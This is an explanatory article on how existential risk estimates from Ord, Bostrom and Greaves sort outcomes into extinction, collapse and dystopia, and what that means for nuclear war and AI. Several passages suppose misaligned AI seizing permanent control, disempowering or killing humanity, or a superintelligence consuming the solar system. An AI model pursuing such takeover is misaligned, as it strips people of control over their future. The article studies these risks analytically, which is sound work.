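# Extinction, Unrecoverable Collapse and Recoverable Collapse in Existential Risk Estimates

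## Risk budgets and why the type of outcome matters

An existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential, whether or not anyone survives. A global catastrophe is a worldwide disaster, however deadly, from which humanity may still recover. Researchers have tried to estimate how likely an existential catastrophe is over the next century, and some have divided the total among possible causes such as nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI). A table of these shares is called a risk budget. Each entry depends on how likely the cause is and which of its consequences count as existential. A nuclear war that kills billions adds nothing to the total if the survivors rebuild. Permanent control by AI systems can count in full even if people live on under it.

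The usual argument for counting this way comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater. He thought most people would choose the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, which accounts for nearly all the deaths. Parfit himself thought the difference between 99% and 100% was "very much greater".

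Parfit pointed out that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilization is only a few thousand years old. If that whole possible history were a single day, five thousand years would take up less than half a second. A war that kills 99% of people would leave survivors whose descendants could live through the rest of that history. Parfit expected classical utilitarians to agree with him because of the happiness that extinction would prevent. He also expected agreement from people who care little about sums of happiness but a great deal about science, the arts and progress towards a just world, because extinction would prevent achievements that only later centuries could have reached.

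Parfit assumed that the surviving 1% could go on to have something like that long history. If they instead never rebuild, live in small bands for some thousands of years and then die out, the war that kills 99% destroys nearly as much of the future as the war that kills 100%. The larger difference is then between peace and the war that kills 99%, as most people believe. How much of the future is lost therefore depends on whether the survivors recover, as well as on how many people die.

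In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, built a general category on Parfit's passage. He counted a risk as existential if it could bring intelligent life that began on Earth to an early end, or permanently and drastically ruin its chances of developing in desirable ways. As a rough estimate of what is at stake, a billion people living on Earth at any one time for a billion years comes to 10<sup>18</sup> years of life, or about 10<sup>16</sup> lives of a century each. Cutting the risk of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point (a probability of 10<sup>-8</sup>) is then worth 10<sup>8</sup> lives in expectation, meaning the average across possible futures, each weighted by its probability. Bostrom openly assumes that the value of lives adds up and that it does not matter when they are lived. A reader who rejects these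 assumptions cannot rely on this calculation, though Parfit's second group would still have reason to keep the ranking.

Bostrom's rule of thumb was to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", which he defined as any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. By this definition, a war that kills 99% of humanity is an OK outcome if humanity fully recovers.

*Extinction of the human species* (2025) notes that researchers have no single precise definition of global catastrophic risk, and that only some global catastrophes would lead to extinction.

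### Ord's 2020 table

The best-known risk budget appears in *The Precipice* (2020), in which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance that each risk would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. Most of the estimates below come from a podcast interview around the book's release, Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. The entries for other environmental damage, other human-caused risks and unforeseen risks come from a review posted by MichaelA, *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020).

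| Cause | Ord's estimate, next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-caused risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-caused risks (dystopias, nanotechnology and others) | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
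| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| **Total** | **1 in 6** |

Ord uses "unaligned AI" for what other authors call misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers or humanity at large did not intend. His estimates add up to about 19%. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is about 18%, which is consistent with 1 in 6 given the rounding. AI makes up a little over half of the sum, and nuclear war, climate change and natural pandemics together make up about 1% of it.

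Ord presented the figures as his own subjective estimates and did not expect the evidence in the book to compel anyone to share them. In the table's caption he warned that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". A reader commenting on MichaelA's review explained that the 3 probably comes from rounding, since many of the entries are powers of ten, and a number rounded to the nearest power of ten can be off by at most the square root of ten, or about 3.2. MichaelA found even this surprisingly precise, and tentatively suggested that the order of magnitude may still be uncertain after research as long as Ord's. He made a partial exception for risks such as asteroid impacts, where there is relevant evidence and the models are fairly well established. If taken at face value, the caveat puts the risk from AI between 1 in 30 and 3 in 10, and the risk from nuclear war between 1 in 3,000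 and 3 in 1,000. Even with AI at the bottom of its range and nuclear war at the top, the risk from AI would be about eleven times as large.

Ord's total of 1 in 6 also reflects his guess that people will recognise the danger and remove roughly half of it. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he would put the total at about 1 in 3 if humanity carried on mostly ignoring these risks. He also dates a catastrophe to the moment humanity loses its potential, which can come well before the deaths. If warming passed the point of no return this century, it would count toward this century's risk even if the collapse came in a later one.

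The odds in the table cover more than extinction. Robert Wiblin introduced them in the interview as chances of human extinction, but Ord replied that 1 in 6 was his best guess at the chance that humanity fails to get through the century "with our potential intact", whether through extinction, an irrevocable collapse of civilization or something similar. Later in the same conversation, he said he was not claiming that AI, the largest entry in the table, was an extinction risk.

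The scope of Ord's AI estimate is unclear in another way. Ord mostly discusses a system that seizes control of the future, but he also mentions a slow handover of power to machines and the deliberate misuse of very powerful systems. MichaelA could not tell whether the 1 in 10 estimate includes the last two, and thought the true total for AI might be higher if it does not.

### How a line breaks down

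An entry in a risk budget can be written as a product:

P(existential catastrophe from a cause) = P(the event happens) × P(a terminal outcome, given the event)

A terminal outcome is any outcome that counts toward the risk budget. It may be extinction or an unrecoverable collapse in which survivors never rebuild civilization. It may also be what Ord calls an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization survives but is locked into a form with little or no value. Permanent disempowerment, in which humans survive but never regain control of their future, may be a terminal outcome too.

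In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord explained two of his risk estimates as the product of two probabilities. For nuclear war, he estimated a 5% chance of a full-scale war in the next century and a 2% chance that such a war would end human potential, which gives 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000. For AI, he estimated a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20% chance that humanity does not come through that transition in charge of its future, which gives 10%.

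Ord's estimates thus make AI a hundred times riskier than nuclear war. He thought smarter-than-human AI was ten times as likely as a full-scale nuclear war, and ten times as likely to end in a terminal outcome if it came. The outcome categories affect these estimates through the chance of a terminal outcome, which he put at 2% for nuclear war and 20% for AI. The 2% reflects his doubt that even a nuclear winter would end civilization everywhere, and the 20% reflects how hard alignment researchers say their problem is. If he had counted every full-scale nuclear war as terminal, his estimate of nuclear risk would be 5%, which is higher than his estimate for engineered pandemics and half his estimate for AI.

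His numbers also imply a 4.9% chance of a full-scale nuclear war that does not end human potential. Such a war could be the deadliest event in history, but it would add nothing to his estimate of existential risk from nuclear war. The same is true of any recoverable collapse, meaning one after which people rebuild civilization. Even a war that was certain to bring down every industrial society on Earth would add nothing if recovery were also certain.

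Such disasters could still matter to existential risk, because they may make other catastrophes more likely. Wiblin's notes on the book record Ord's estimate that great-power war effectively poses more than one percentage point of existential risk over the century. That is at least ten times his entire estimate for nuclear war, so most of the risk from great-power war must be counted under other entries in his total.

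The products can be compared directly across causes, but the factors depend on which event the author starts from. Ord's 2% for nuclear war starts with the war already under way, which is a disaster in itself. His 20% for AI starts with the building of an AI smarter than humans, which is not itself a disaster, so it has to cover everything between that invention and the loss of control. If the nuclear estimate started instead from "states keep large nuclear arsenals for another century", the event's probability would be much higher, the chance of a terminal outcome would be correspondingly lower, and the product would still be 1 in 1,000.

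Splitting the estimates this way does show how far each could move. Ord based his 50% chance of smarter-than-human AI this century partly on surveys of experts and the public at the time. If its arrival were certain and nothing else changed, his estimate of existential risk from AI would double to 1 in 5. Any further rise, and most of any fall, would have to come from a different view of what happens after it arrives. If a full-scale nuclear war were certain, his estimate of existential risk from nuclear war would be twenty times higher.

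### Revisions since 2020

Ord reviewed his four best-known risk estimates in a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*. He described the direction of change but gave no new numbers. The original estimates were rounded, mostly to the nearest factor of ten, and in his view "none of them have moved that far".

Climate risk has fallen, as emissions are heading between the lower two of the four standard pathways, well below the worst case behind many of the direst forecasts. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has also narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. The new range excludes some good outcomes as well as bad ones, but existential risk depends mostly on the extreme end, which has shrunk.

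Nuclear risk has risen, through both the chance of war and the chance that a war would have a terminal outcome. Russia's invasion of Ukraine brought nuclear powers closer to war. The last major arms treaty between the United States and Russia was due to lapse in February 2026, and Ord thought stockpiles would most likely grow as a result. Larger stockpiles would also affect the chance of a terminal outcome, because his low estimate for nuclear risk was based partly on the size of existing arsenals.

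Ord found the picture mixed for both pandemics and AI. Covid vaccines arrived within a year, when the previous record for any vaccine was ten years, but risky research on pathogens continued much as before and language models were starting to make dangerous knowledge easier to get. Governments had begun to take the risk from AI seriously, but the largest technology companies had begun to race each other. Ord was somewhat reassured that language models, unlike the game-playing systems he had in mind when writing the book, were not inherently agents pursuing goals.

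That reassurance has since weakened. In a November 2025 podcast interview, *Toby Ord – Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, Ord said that newer training methods had made the models more like agents again. He called the case for existential risk from AI "certainly less speculative now" and judged AI the greatest risk at present, but again gave no new odds. He named four routes to disaster: takeover by an AI, takeover by people using AI, human extinction through AI-assisted weapons such as engineered viruses, and a gradual loss of control. He did not know which was the most dangerous. The routes lead to different kinds of outcome, and not all of them fit the 2020 table. Ord had discussed AI-assisted bioweapons under pandemics in the 2024 talk but listed them under AI in 2025, so anyone drawing up a new budget would have to choose one category or count them twice.

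More recent public estimates tend to cover AI alone. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that the term, short for "probability of doom", has suddenly become mainstream, and quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who puts the chance of AI killing all humans above 10%. The mathematician Timothy Gowers uses "x-risk", once short for existential risk of every kind, to mean only extinction by AI (*How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, 2026). Hubinger's figure is close to Ord's 1 in 10, but it excludes futures in which AI takes control and people survive.

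## How Bostrom and Ord classify the outcomes

Unlike Hubinger's estimate, Bostrom's and Ord's classifications include futures in which people survive. Bostrom published one in 2002 and a revised one in 2013, and Ord published a shorter one in 2020. All three cover roughly the same outcomes, but their categories have different boundaries, so the same nuclear war or AI takeover can be classified differently.

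### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), counted a disaster as existential if it affects all of humanity and either annihilates it or irreversibly cripples its potential. He called lesser worldwide disasters "endurable". A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be endurable in this sense, however horrible, because humanity could eventually recover. He then divided existential disasters into four classes, with names inspired by a T. S. Eliot poem and a book on general relativity:

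- In a bang, intelligent life that began on Earth goes extinct in a relatively sudden disaster, whether by accident or through a deliberate act of destruction.
- In a crunch, human life continues in some form, but humanity permanently loses its chance to develop into "posthumanity", a society of beings with far greater mental and physical abilities and much longer lives.
- In a shriek, some form of posthumanity does arise, but it realizes only an extremely narrow part of what is possible and desirable.
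- In a whimper, a posthuman civilization arises and then evolves, gradually and irrevocably, until the things people value have disappeared or almost disappeared.

Bostrom listed "nuclear holocaust" as a bang. He tentatively ranked it second among the bangs by probability of causing extinction, below the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology and above both badly programmed superintelligence and engineered viruses. He argued only that nobody could rule out that an all-out nuclear war would kill everyone, because scientists did not understand its climatic effects well, future arms races could produce larger arsenals than those of the Cold War, and survivors living in stone-age conditions might die out later.

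In discussing crunches, however, he used all-out nuclear war as his example of a disaster that people might survive. The war would be a crunch if civilization then collapsed and never returned to its current level of technology, perhaps because earlier generations had already used up the most accessible coal, oil and minerals. All-out nuclear war therefore belongs to two classes, depending on what happens to the survivors. He did not consider a smaller exchange, such as one between India and Pakistan, an existential risk.

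Bostrom also listed superintelligence with faulty goals under both bangs and shrieks. A superintelligence is an AI, or other mind, far more capable than any human. In his example of a bang, people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. In the shriek, a badly programmed superintelligence takes over and carries out the faulty goals it was given. He also counted a world run by the few people who control the first superintelligence as a shriek, if their values were narrow enough.

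In 2002, Bostrom discussed only in a footnote a superintelligence that leaves people alive but holds humanity back indefinitely, which is close to what later authors call permanent disempowerment. He doubted that this could count as a "whimper", though he probably meant "crunch", since the note belongs to the list of crunches. He thought the outcome would usually be a shriek instead, because a system able to do this would usually count as a form of posthumanity itself.

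Bostrom judged crunches much less probable than bangs and advised readers not to let them dominate their thinking. He offered little argument for this beyond doubts about particular cases. For example, he thought surviving records of today's technology could make rebuilding easier, and that any genetic decline in intelligence would be too slow to matter. He gave no separate odds for nuclear war causing extinction and causing permanent collapse, but his general judgment suggests that in 2002 he saw it more as a possible cause of extinction. He thought shrieks had "substantial probability". Across all four classes, he thought it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%.

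### The 2013 revision

In a 2013 paper in *Global Policy*, Bostrom proposed maximizing the chance of an "OK outcome" and replaced the four classes with new ones. The new classes depend on two definitions. "Humanity" means intelligent life that originated on Earth, and "technological maturity" means having capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible levels.

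- Human extinction: humanity goes extinct before reaching technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. In an unrecovered collapse, it loses much of its present economic and technological capability and never regains it. In plateauing, progress levels off, perhaps somewhat above the present level. In recurrent collapse, civilization falls and recovers again and again.
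- Flawed realization: humanity reaches technological maturity in a way that yields only a small part of the value it could have had, and nobody can feasibly put this right. In an unconsummated realization, humanity never puts its technology to good use. In an ephemeral realization, it does so at first, but the good state is bound to degenerate.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects, and later developments permanently ruin them.

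Bostrom's 2013 classification splits the scenarios he called whimpers in 2002 between two categories. His main example in 2002 was evolutionary competition that gradually wears away everything people value. In 2013 he listed a similar process, competition among machine intelligences, as an ephemeral realization. His other whimper, conquest by an extraterrestrial civilization, became a case of subsequent ruination. He included that category mainly for completeness, since people today can do little about it except reach maturity in good condition.

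Recurrent collapse is also new. Bostrom thought it would need an unusual cause, strong enough to bring down global civilization but too weak to kill everyone. The cause would also have to recur each time people rebuilt, whatever they had learned from earlier failures. The more cycles a scenario includes, the less likely it is that humanity keeps repeating them instead of reaching maturity or collapsing permanently and perhaps going extinct.

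Extinction no longer has to be sudden, so it now covers a nuclear war whose survivors die out over several centuries, a case that fitted neither bangs nor crunches well. But this also makes extinction overlap with permanent stagnation. If people never reach technological maturity, they will presumably die out eventually, at the latest when the brightening Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years. If the definitions are read literally, almost every permanent stagnation is therefore also an extinction before technological maturity. The classes stay separate only if "extinction" means dying out within some shorter period, which Bostrom did not specify.

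Bostrom also changed his treatment of nuclear war. He mentioned global thermonuclear war under permanent stagnation, mostly to express doubt. He wrote that one might expect people to rebuild civilization eventually even after a complete collapse, so a plausible scenario of unrecovered collapse has to explain why they would not.

The 2013 scheme has no separate entry for misaligned AI. The nearest example is an unconsummated realization in which machines replace biological intelligence but have no conscious experience, so the resulting world could be rich and capable with nobody to enjoy it. Bostrom also wrote in a note that a sufficiently powerful civilization of superintelligent machines would already count as technologically mature. Together, these passages make a successful takeover by misaligned AI a flawed realization, even if the AI kills every human.

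### Ord's three outcomes

In *The Precipice*, Ord reduced the list to three by asking what kind of world humanity gets locked into. Extinction is a world without humans, and unrecoverable collapse is a world without civilization. An unrecoverable dystopia is a world with "civilization intact", but permanently stuck in a terrible form with "little or no value". Ord calls the last two "failed continuation", and *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* (2020) uses that term for every existential catastrophe short of extinction.

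*The Precipice* includes an example of each kind of failed continuation. In one, a disaster returns people everywhere to a life without farming and damages the environment so badly that the survivors can never rebuild. In the other, a totalitarian state like the one in Orwell's *1984* takes over the world and uses indoctrination, surveillance and force to make rebellion impossible. Temporary setbacks do not qualify, and Ord sets aside "new dark ages" for humanity in the book's introduction.

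Ord subdivides dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, gives his terms as "undesired" if nobody wants the dystopia, "enforced" if only some people do, and "desired" if most or all do. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* (2020) quotes Ord's examples of desired dystopias. They include a world that locks in a single fundamentalist religion, and one where people, not realizing the loss, deliberately replace themselves with something much less valuable, such as machines that cannot feel.

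Ord's dystopia class is much broader than the name suggests. It includes an irrevocable decision to give up further technological progress, which Ord considers an existential catastrophe if humanity's potential is far greater than what it has achieved so far. This has to be a dystopia in his scheme because civilization survives. He compares the decision to parents choosing not to educate their child, who does not suffer immediately but may lose a great deal over a lifetime. Bostrom would call the same outcome plateauing, a kind of permanent stagnation.

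Some of these outcomes would not be global catastrophes in the ordinary sense. *Venn diagrams* points out that a totalitarian regime could take control with little or no bloodshed or economic damage, and that people in a desired dystopia might never recognize it as a disaster. The same could be true of a gradual loss of control to AI.

In Ord's scheme, a nuclear war would be an extinction if everyone died and an unrecoverable collapse if the survivors never rebuilt. He also counts the outcome as extinction if some people are still alive when civilization falls but the largest surviving group is too small to sustain itself. He expects that extinctions would probably happen this way.

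It is less clear where misaligned AI belongs. According to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020), Ord compared the danger to an extremely powerful totalitarian taking control of humanity's future. That suggests a dystopia, and it is consistent with his remark to Wiblin that he was not claiming AI was an extinction risk. But "civilization intact" is an odd description of a world that AI systems run for their own purposes while people live on at the margins. That world may have a flourishing technological civilization that is no longer a human one. If the AI systems left people only enough land to forage on, human civilization would be gone, as in a collapse, but for a different reason. "Permanent disempowerment" is a more natural name for both cases, and it avoids having to decide whose civilization has survived.

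| Outcome | Bostrom 2002 | Bostrom 2013 | Ord 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sudden disaster kills everyone and leaves no successors | Bang | Human extinction | Extinction |
| Survivors never rebuild | Crunch | Permanent stagnation (unrecovered collapse) | Unrecoverable collapse |
| Civilization keeps falling and recovering | Crunch, by definition | Permanent stagnation (recurrent collapse) | No obvious place |
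| Progress stops for good near today's level | Crunch | Permanent stagnation (plateauing) | Unrecoverable dystopia, if the lost potential is large enough |
| An advanced civilization has little value from the start | Shriek | Flawed realization (unconsummated) | Unrecoverable dystopia |
| An advanced civilization starts well but is bound to decay | Whimper | Flawed realization (ephemeral) | Depends on how it ends |
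| A later disaster ruins an advanced civilization with good prospects | Whimper, if the ruin is gradual | Subsequent ruination | Depends on how it ends |
| **All-out nuclear war** | Listed as a bang; a crunch if survivors never regain today's technology | Extinction or unrecovered collapse, though Bostrom expects recovery | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse |
| **Takeover by misaligned AI** | Bang or shriek | Flawed realization, by definition | Extinction or unrecoverable dystopia |

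Several cells in the table follow from the definitions, not from anything Bostrom or Ord wrote about that case. The columns differ mainly in emphasis for nuclear war, but they differ in substance for AI, because a takeover that kills everyone is a bang in Bostrom (2002), a flawed realization in Bostrom (2013) and an extinction in Ord (2020). The total risk would be the same under each scheme, since all of these outcomes count as existential catastrophes, but the share that an author reports as "extinction" could be very different.

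### Who counts as humanity

The differences over AI come from how "humanity" is defined. Bostrom's 2013 definition includes any intelligent life from Earth, and he explained in a note that "intelligent" could mean able to develop language, science, technology and cumulative culture. He defined humanity this broadly because he saw no reason to think a species' biological boundaries match what people have reason to value.

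Ord uses moral agency to decide who counts as humanity. *Existential risks are not just about humanity* (2020), another post for Convergence Analysis, quotes him explaining that he focuses on humans because they are the only beings known to respond to moral reasons and arguments. If people "somehow give rise to new kinds of moral agents", he counts those beings as humanity too.

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Greaves (2023) worked towards a definition by correcting simpler ones, starting with the extinction of the human species. One fault with this definition is that humanity will eventually die out whatever happens, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so only a premature extinction can be a catastrophe. Another is that a successor to humanity could have the intelligence and high degree of sentience that make humans especially valuable from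 an impartial point of view. Sentience here means the capacity for experiences that are good or bad for the one who has them.

She then considered "intelligent and sentient life on Earth" but rejected "on Earth", because the relevant kind of life would survive if people settled other planets and the Earth became uninhabitable. An unrelated alien civilization would not make up for the loss of everyone here, so her final version is "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". The word "sentient" is the only important difference from Bostrom's wording, and four cases show why it matters.

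In the first case, an AI kills everyone and builds its own civilization. *Homo sapiens* is extinct, but intelligent life from Earth is not, because people built the AI here. On Bostrom's 2013 definition, "humanity" has survived and even reached technological maturity, and the outcome is a catastrophe because the new civilization has so little value. The same wording creates a problem in the 2002 scheme, where a bang requires the extinction of intelligent life from Earth. The machine that consumes the solar system is therefore a bang only if it does not itself count as intelligent life. Ord would presumably call the case extinction if the AI does not respond to moral reasons. Under Greaves's definition, it is extinction if the AI has no experiences. If it does, intelligent and sentient life continues, and whether the outcome is a catastrophe depends on what those lives are like.

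In a note, Greaves describes a case where an AI without sentience wipes out humanity and then creates large numbers of other beings with very good lives. She thinks this need not be an existential catastrophe, even though every being her definition covers has died. The extinction test works well in ordinary cases because extinction normally destroys the value of the future, but a sufficiently unusual successor can preserve that value.

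The second case is a future in which conscious machines succeed humans without a massacre. Perhaps people copy their minds into computers, or choose to have no more biological children. None of the three definitions counts this as extinction, provided that the machines are moral agents, as Ord requires. *Venn diagrams* also does not count replacement as extinction if people would be happy with the descendants who replace them. If the machines turn out to feel nothing, all three would count the loss as existential, but Bostrom would class it as an unconsummated realization, Ord as a desired dystopia, and Greaves as extinction.

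A third possibility is that humans die out and another intelligent species evolves millions of years later. Bostrom's definition seems to include the new species in "humanity", since it too would be intelligent life from Earth. But he discussed this case under human extinction and counted every premature human extinction as an existential catastrophe, even if some would be "relatively benign". The Convergence Analysis post quotes a 2009 paper in which he wrote that the fate of a substitute species would not strictly be part of humanity's future. The post therefore uses the wording humanity "or its descendants". Like Ord's wording, this excludes the new species, which would not descend from humans. Greaves's definition does not specify whether a long gap counts as an extinction when similar life appears again.

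Bostrom gave two reasons not to rely on another intelligent species replacing humans. A disaster that killed all humans would in many cases also kill the great apes and other close relatives, making it less likely that intelligence would evolve again. If it did, the new species might not share the qualities that people have reason to value.

If humans evolve into a different species, or use technology to become one, *Homo sapiens* will have disappeared, but Bostrom, Ord and Greaves would not call this extinction. Bostrom also suggested that permanently ruling out such a change could itself be an existential catastrophe.

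| Case | Only *Homo sapiens* counts | Bostrom 2013 | Ord 2020 | Greaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone and builds its own civilization | Extinction | Flawed realization, if the civilization has little value | Extinction, unless the AI is a moral agent | Extinction, unless the AI is sentient |
| Conscious machines succeed humans | Extinction | Not extinction | Not extinction if they are moral agents | Not extinction |
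| A new intelligent species evolves after humans die out | Extinction | Extinction in the discussion, but not by the literal definition | Extinction | Unclear |
| Humans evolve into another species | Extinction | Not extinction | Not extinction | Not extinction |

These distinctions hardly matter for nuclear war, which leaves no successors unless another species evolves much later. They matter a great deal for AI, because the AI that causes the disaster may also be a candidate successor to humanity. If a survey asks for the chance of "human extinction from AI" without defining the term, respondents may therefore be answering different questions.

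### Where values enter

Bostrom noted that human extinction and permanent stagnation are descriptive classes, so someone who knew all the facts about a future could tell whether it belonged to either without deciding whether it was good. Classifying a future as flawed realization or subsequent ruination requires a value judgment, because "flawed" and "ruined" mean that the future falls far short of what it should have been. Bostrom thought some of these judgments would be uncontroversial. For example, he expected almost everyone to agree that a small population barely surviving in a wrecked ecosystem, with great technological powers unused, had failed to realize its potential.

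Other cases are harder to classify because people disagree about how to compare a larger population with a happier one, and about how far human nature should change. Bostrom imagined a perfectly reliable genie who would grant humanity any future it wished for. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they might choose a badly flawed future without noticing the flaw.

Bostrom's 2002 paper considers the view that a desirable future has to include as many as possible of the people alive today. On this view, even a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years from now would be a shriek, because almost everyone now living would have died first, barring a breakthrough in life extension or the widespread freezing of the dead. Bostrom left open whether to accept this view, but anyone who does must treat the ordinary death rate as part of a possible existential disaster.

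Ord's scheme has a similar division, although he does not describe it that way. Whether civilization has collapsed for good is a factual question once an author has settled how deep the collapse must be, but whether a surviving civilization has "little or no value" is a value judgment. Nuclear war contributes to estimates of total existential risk mostly through extinction and collapse, while misaligned AI contributes partly through dystopia or flawed realization. Two people could agree on everything that would happen after an AI takeover and still give different estimates of the existential risk from AI, because one of them sees more value in the resulting world. They would have less room to disagree in this way about a nuclear war that nobody recovers from.

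Even the descriptive classes reflect a choice about what to measure. Permanent stagnation means never reaching technological maturity, so a peaceful and fair world that stays near today's level of technology for a billion years is by definition an existential catastrophe. This is one of Cremer and Kemp's main objections to the field in *Democratising Risk* (2024). They expect many people to find it unintuitive that Bostrom's framework puts such a world in the same broad category as extinction through nuclear war.

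Cremer and Kemp argue that the definition expresses an outlook they call the "techno-utopian approach". It combines the hope that humans will become something better than human, a form of utilitarianism that adds up the happiness of everyone who will ever live, and a belief that the long-run future matters most. Few people share all of these views. In one survey of philosophers that Cremer and Kemp cite, fewer than a quarter identified with consequentialism, the broader family of views that includes utilitarianism. They accept that popularity does not settle whether a moral view is correct, but they argue that the study of threats to everyone should not depend on the values of a small and powerful group.

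Ord tried to avoid the problem by leaving "potential" open. He proposed that humanity first reach a state of safety and then spend a long time working out what kind of future it wants, a process he calls the Long Reflection. Cremer and Kemp object that nobody can tell whether humanity is safe from losing its potential before deciding what that potential is. They anticipate the reply that some disasters, such as an asteroid strike, would rule out many futures that people with very different outlooks might want. They largely accept this for extinction but expect much less agreement about other outcomes. Ord counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, for example, and they ask why someone who values virtue, freedom or equality should agree.

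This objection is strong against plateauing, since a person can reasonably deny that a stable and fair world with today's technology is a disaster. It is weaker against unrecoverable collapse, because billions of people would probably die in the process, and almost everyone wants to prevent that. But those deaths are not what makes the collapse existential for Ord, so a reader who cares about them and not about the lost civilization would want the outcomes classified differently.

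Cremer and Kemp also find the definitions too vague for repeatable risk assessment. None specifies how much potential must be lost, or how certain it must be that the loss is permanent. Ord acknowledges leaving the threshold vague, though he means that very little potential would remain. Cremer and Kemp add that drawing a firm line between existential and other global catastrophes assumes more knowledge of how societies respond to disasters than anyone has.

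Cremer and Kemp therefore propose dividing the field into four areas. Extinction ethics would cover whether and why human extinction is bad, and existential ethics would cover which forms of society are good or bad, now and in the far future. The other two areas would cover the causes and probabilities of global catastrophes and of human extinction. Researchers could then estimate the chance that a war or an AI system kills everyone without first agreeing on what an ideal future looks like. The division would also help stop the media from reporting Ord's 1 in 6 as a chance of extinction, as they often do. Cremer and Kemp do not expect the areas to separate completely, because judging whether a safety measure is worth its downsides still requires some view of what makes a society good.

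The main reply is that defining existential risk as extinction alone leaves out outcomes that may be about as bad. Greaves gives three examples. After a nuclear war or pandemic, a much smaller population might live at subsistence level and never regain advanced technology. A totalitarian regime might use advanced technology to keep permanent control of the world. Extreme climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support without bringing extinction any closer. She looks for a definition that covers any outcome nearly as bad as premature extinction, which leads her to definitions based on expected value.

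She also points out that not everyone thinks extinction is very bad. Some philosophers see little or no loss in future people never being born, some give priority to preventing suffering, and some think other animals would be better off without humans. Many of them would still regard permanent totalitarian rule as a catastrophe. In *The Precipice*, Ord considers views that see no reason to prevent extinction for the sake of future people. He argues that all but the least plausible of these still support protecting future generations from an unrecoverable collapse, because those generations would exist with or without the collapse and would be much worse off after it. A table restricted to extinction would omit the outcomes that readers with such views have most reason to prevent.

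Greaves reports that Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt both suggested to her that a purely descriptive definition might have advantages, for instance in scientific settings that discourage explicit talk of values. The only purely descriptive definitions she found were based on extinction, and these were too narrow for her purposes. She preferred to keep "existential catastrophe" as a partly evaluative term, which researchers could use to pick out the most worrying events before studying each one in less value-laden terms. This is close to what Cremer and Kemp want, and the remaining disagreement is mainly about whether outcomes other than extinction belong in the same total. Ord's table gives only one number for each cause, so a reader who accepts extinction and collapse as terminal outcomes but rejects some of his dystopias cannot use it to calculate their own total.

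## When a collapse counts as unrecoverable

Existential risk estimates exclude recoverable collapses, so they depend on how "unrecoverable" is defined. The definition has to specify how far civilization must fall, what the survivors must regain, and how long they have to regain it. Authors set these criteria differently, so two people who expect the same war with the same consequences can still disagree about whether the survivors recovered.

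### How far civilization has to fall

In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord described a collapse as the loss of civilization everywhere, leaving a world like that of 15,000 years ago. By this standard, a war that destroyed every factory and power station on Earth would not count as a collapse if some countries still had farms, towns and writing.

Most other authors set a lower threshold, the loss of industry. A Happier World, a video channel that summarized the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), defines collapse as society losing the ability to make most industrial and post-industrial technology. Rodriguez (2020), in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause human extinction?*, sets a still lower threshold, requiring almost all the world's critical systems, such as power, industrial farming and effective government, to fail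 at the same time for more than six months. A collapse in this sense could be over within a year.

The choice of threshold affects which evidence about recovery is relevant. Because civilization has arisen independently more than five times, Ord found it hard to believe that it would have only a 10% chance of returning. Wiblin pointed out that the industrial revolution has happened only once, and that some people think it depended on unusual technological and political circumstances. There is therefore much less historical evidence about whether industry would return than about whether civilization would.

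Neither count is strong evidence. Humans had existed for roughly 200,000 years before farming began, about 12,000 years ago, as the last glacial period ended. The separate origins of civilization show that people in many places could take this step in a warm and stable climate, but not how they would manage in a different one. Jehn (2024), in *How long until recovery after collapse*, was more pessimistic about the same history. He gave the step from foraging to farming a low chance of happening again, because people would probably have taken it much earlier if it were easy. He thought the chance might be higher if the climate was what had held people back. Industry spread from Britain to the rest of the world before another region could develop it separately, so nobody can tell whether its appearance was likely or lucky.

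Ord acknowledged that he might be focusing on the wrong level of collapse. Shallower collapses are easier to recover from, but they could be so much more likely that they account for more of the risk. Suppose a war is ten times as likely to destroy industry as to destroy civilization. The loss of industry then contributes just as much existential risk even if survivors are only a tenth as likely to never recover from it. Ord's scheme has no obvious place for a world that farms for the rest of its history but never regains industry. Civilization would survive, so "unrecoverable dystopia" is the closest fit, but few readers would look for the long-term effects of a nuclear war under that heading.

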